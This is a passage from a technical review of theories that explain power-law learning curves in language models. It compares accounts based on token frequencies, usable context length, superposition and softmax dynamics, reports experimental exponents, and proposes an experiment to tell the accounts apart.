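Eric Michaud and colleagues (2023) apply the same idea to networks in their "quantization model", with separate skills in place of facts. For ζ = 0.25, the exponent is again 0.2, and the expected error is about 0.27 after 1,000 examples and 0.068 after a million.

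The manifold with k = 20 and the facts with ζ = 0.25 produce the same slope, so we can't identify the mechanism from the slope alone. Novikov concludes more generally that several mechanisms generate curves of the same shape, so an observed curve reveals little about the learner's inner structure. Novikov also argues that the shape mainly reflects how often the learner meets different situations. Testing that claim requires measuring the frequencies independently of the curve.

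For text, it isn't clear what to count as a "fact". Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that the frequency of the i-th most common token falls roughly as 1/i. If each token were a fact, ζ would be close to zero, and the formula would predict almost no improvement with more data. The facts must therefore be something other than single tokens, and the theory doesn't specify what they are.

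Token frequencies can be enough in a simpler setting. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that uses fixed random features to predict each token from the previous one alone. It derives the model's loss from the token frequencies, the vocabulary size and the model's width, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of text. However, these curves plot loss against width, so they are not learning curves.

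The frequency account also has a consequence that we can check without identifying the facts. If a network can hold N facts and keeps the most common ones, its error from limited size is of order N^(−ζ). The exponent for data, ζ/(1+ζ), should then be smaller than the exponent for model size, ζ. Barkeshli and colleagues' fit to Chinchilla gives 0.37 for data and 0.35 for size, and their own small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) gave about 0.51 and 0.35. In both cases the data exponent is larger, contrary to the prediction. A defender could reply that the number of facts a network can hold may not grow in proportion to its number of parameters, but then the theory needs another unknown exponent.

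### The longest usable context

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, make the most specific prediction so far. Their idea is that more training text allows a model to use tokens from further back. Let t be the number of earlier tokens that a model can see. The theory needs two statistics of the text:

- **Conditional entropy.** H_t is the lowest loss that any model could reach if it saw only the last t tokens. It falls as t grows, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that H_t − H_∞ is proportional to t^(−γ).
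- **Correlation.** For each pair of tokens a and b, take the probability that b appears t places after a, and subtract the probability we would expect if the two were independent. The results form a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its largest singular value measures the strongest association at distance t, and they assume that this is proportional to t^(−ρ).

The exponent then follows in three steps.

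1. **Noise.** With n training tokens, an estimate of any entry in the table has a random error of order n^(−1/2). The learner can detect associations at distance t only if t^(−ρ) is larger than a multiple of this error.
2. **Usable context.** The largest distance that passes this test is t*, which is of order n^(1/(2ρ)). Tokens further back are no help yet.
3. **Loss.** Suppose the model makes nearly perfect use of the last t* tokens and none of the earlier ones. Its loss is then close to the conditional entropy at t*, and the part above the floor is of order (t*)^(−γ), or

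**n^(−γ/(2ρ)).**

Step 3 requires fast learning within the usable context. If the loss at a fixed context length approaches its limit only as n^(−δ), the exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2ρ). Cagnetta and colleagues expect kernel methods, shallow networks and models that count short sequences of tokens to learn too slowly, because the number of possible contexts grows quickly with t.

Step 1 can also fail on artificial data. Suppose each token is a random bit, except that some bits are the sum of two earlier ones, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Neither earlier bit is correlated with the later bit on its own, but together they determine it. A learner could therefore use the context to predict the later bit even though every pairwise correlation is zero. The theory assumes that natural text is rarely like this.

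### Predictions for stories and Wikipedia

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They calculated ρ by counting pairs of tokens. Counting doesn't work for γ because almost every long context occurs only once. Instead, they used the losses of trained models with t tokens of context as upper limits on H_t.

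They then trained a separate transformer from scratch on each of several amounts of each text. Most of the models had about 98 million parameters, and some had more. To make data the limiting factor, they tuned the training settings for each amount and checked whether larger models did better.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent ρ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
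| **Predicted exponent, γ/(2ρ)** | **0.185 ± 0.013** | **0.141 ± 0.025** |
| Measured, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

The measured values are given as 95% confidence intervals. On TinyStories, the formula implies that ten times as much text makes the usable context 3.7 times as long, which reduces the loss above the floor by about 35%. Halving the loss above the floor takes about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and 136 times for WikiText.

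The agreement is impressive because nothing in the formula comes from fitting the loss against n. The theory also predicts the correct order of the two datasets. But the comparison covers only two datasets, and the estimate for TinyStories drifts downward as the fit includes larger samples. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to break down when t* approaches the longest context a model can accept.

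They also tested the mechanism more directly. If the theory is right, dividing n by t^(2ρ) and multiplying the loss by t^γ should place the curves for different context lengths on a single curve, and to a good approximation it did. On TinyStories, the losses for contexts of up to 12 tokens also approached their limits faster than n^(−0.185), as step 3 requires.

Transformers in the style of Meta's LLaMA models are an unexplained exception. Their TinyStories curves lined up best with ρ between 0.6 and 0.7, well below the measured 0.88. The formula would give an exponent of 0.25 for ρ = 0.65, but the learning curve of these models was still compatible with 0.185.

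### How far the prediction reaches

Using trained models to estimate γ weakens the claim to predict the curve from data alone. Someone must first train at least one good model on a large sample, and by then they could already measure much of the curve. For WikiText, the central estimate also rests on only three context lengths, because the losses at longer ones had not settled. However, several kinds of model, including one that counts sequences in the text, gave consistent values of γ for TinyStories, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text and not of one architecture.

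The floor complicates the comparison with other work, because the derivation concerns the loss above H_∞, but Cagnetta and colleagues describe power-law fits to the loss itself. If the loss L at sample size n equals H_t at t = t*, the slope of log L against log n is the slope of log H_t against log t, divided by 2ρ, with or without a floor. The agreement can therefore still support the mechanism, even if neither slope is the final exponent. However, if half of the loss in the fitted range were floor, a slope of 0.185 for the whole loss would correspond to an exponent of 0.37 for the part above the floor, close to the value for Chinchilla.

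The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. In WikiText, correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. According to the theory, the learning curve should therefore bend once the usable context passes that length, and the current value of ρ would no longer apply.

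### Power laws without power-law data

Every theory above derives a power law in the loss from some power law in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law without one in the data. They connected 8,192 nodes at random with about 53,000 edges and generated sequences by moving from each node to a random neighbour. All nodes have similar numbers of neighbours, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the next node, and its loss above the floor fell as n^(−0.75). The best exponential fit had a squared error about 24 times that of the power law.

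A learner that counts how often each node follows another has an excess loss of order 1/n. It estimates a finite list of probabilities, each with a variance of order 1/n, and the excess loss is proportional to the squared errors. On the same data, the exponent is therefore 1 for counting and 0.75 for the transformer.

This result refutes the general claim that power-law learning curves need power laws in the data, but it doesn't contradict Cagnetta and colleagues' formula. In a random walk, the next node depends only on the current one, so a longer context doesn't improve prediction. All the excess loss comes from imperfect use of a single token, and δ sets the exponent.

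Another of Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments is harder to reconcile with the formula. They trained two-layer transformers on a series of increasingly realistic texts:

| Training text | Exponent for data, β |
|---|---|
| Each token depends only on the previous one, with frequencies taken from web text | 0.55 |
| Output of a one-layer transformer trained on web text | 0.47 |
| Output of a two-layer transformer trained on web text | 0.46 |
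| Web text itself | 0.51 |

Only one earlier token matters in the first text, while distant tokens matter a great deal in the last. If the growth of the usable context determined the exponent β, we would expect β to differ clearly between the two, but it stays near 0.5 throughout. However, these networks were shallow and processed at most 100 tokens at a time, and Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail for shallow networks. The analyses also differ in whether they subtract a floor, so running both on the same curves would show how much of the disagreement is real.

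### A cause inside the network

Liu, Liu and Gore propose that power laws can arise from how networks store information. A network often has to represent many more features than it has dimensions. It can give each of the most common features its own dimension and ignore the rest, or it can represent all of them as overlapping directions, which is known as superposition.

They compared the two cases in a small model that compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. Without superposition, the loss was roughly the total frequency of the ignored features, so it followed a power law in the width only if the frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss was inversely proportional to the width whether the frequencies fell as a power law, exponentially or linearly. This is because overlaps between feature directions cause the errors, and when many directions share m dimensions,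 the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m. The frequencies affected the exponent under strong superposition only when a few features were much more common than the rest.

Four families of language models showed the same pattern, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for width. This is strong evidence that a power law need not come from the data. But the finding concerns model size, and Liu and colleagues say they did not study the amount of data. Superposition therefore explains a different curve from the one Cagnetta and colleagues predict.

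Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, extend the argument to data. They propose that the loss above the floor falls as n^(−1/3) for a wide range of texts, and that the text mainly affects the constant multiplying this term. They attribute the exponent to the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. In their account, the gradients shrink as the predictions get sharper, so each further step of training lowers the loss by less. In support, they cite exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 from two analyses of Chinchilla, and report exponents between 0.31 and 0.37 from their own fits to four of the Pythia language models.

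The Pythia exponents come from the loss during single training runs, so they describe training curves. Liu and Gore convert them to learning curves by assuming that the model sees each token once, so more steps also mean more data. They conclude that a shortage of steps may limit current models, and that reusing old text could reduce the loss further. Cagnetta and colleagues aimed for the opposite case, where data are scarce and computation is not. The two exponents could both be correct for different quantities.

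Liu and Gore suggest another way to reconcile them. Exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 agree with the early part of training, when predictions are still vague and the details of the data matter. The later part is steeper, with an exponent near 1/3. This is plausible, but the boundary between the two regimes has to be fixed in advance, because otherwise almost any exponent between 0.14 and 0.33 would fit one regime or a mixture of both.

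### Does the architecture change the exponent?

Two learners can have very different exponents on the same data, as with the kernels that compared inputs patch by patch. Wang reviews similar evidence for neural networks. In networks that predict the forces between atoms, building in the symmetries of the problem changed the exponents for data, parameters and computation. In experiments on toy languages with a hierarchical grammar, convolutional networks, whose local connections and shared weights match the structure of the grammar, therefore learned faster than transformers.

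Other changes do not alter the exponent. Wang also cites Yamini Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that exponents for data stayed stable under several interventions. In Cagnetta and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers had learning curves compatible with the same prediction. An architecture seems to change the exponent when it fits the structure of the task in a new way, and most variations on the transformer seem not to do so. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) notes that exponents can also depend on how experimenters preprocess the data and on whether the network learns new features during training.

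Wang's mathematical model shows that data statistics predict the exponent of a learning curve only if we also know the order in which the learner acquires the parts of the target. The model divides the target into independent components and ranks them by size, so that the j-th has a squared size of j^(−1.6). A learner that acquires them from largest to smallest has an error of order N^(−0.6) after acquiring N of them. If the learner postpones some of the large ones, its error can fall much more slowly. For the same target, Wang constructs orders of acquisition with exponents of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.40.

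### An experiment to separate the accounts

Wang proposes training two kinds of network on each of two tasks and measuring all four exponents. Synthetic text would suit this well, because a designer can set γ and ρ separately. Suppose one text has γ/(2ρ) = 0.15 and the other 0.30, and we train a transformer and a convolutional network on each.

| Account | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
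| Language statistics fix the exponent | 0.15 for both networks | 0.30 for both networks |
| One exponent for all texts | about 0.33 for both | about 0.33 for both |
| Data and architecture act together | differs between the networks | differs between the networks, perhaps in the opposite order |

The two texts should have the same token frequencies, so that these can't explain a difference. The designer knows how the text was generated, and so may be able to calculate the floor instead of fitting it. At each n, training should continue until further steps no longer help, so that a shortage of steps isn't mistaken for a shortage of data. The samples must also be large enough for the predictions to become sharp, because Liu and Gore expect their exponent only then.

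Part of this experiment has been done. Cagnetta and colleagues report that, when predicting the last token of sequences in a toy language, transformers agreed with their theory and convolutional networks did better. This counts against any rule that uses data statistics alone. The experiment still needs a second text whose structure favours the transformer. If which network learned faster depended on the text, the exponent would have to depend on both the data and the architecture.

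Natural text allows a simpler test. Researchers could calculate ρ from pairs of tokens in a third collection, estimate γ with a model that only counts sequences, and publish the predicted exponent before training any network on that collection.
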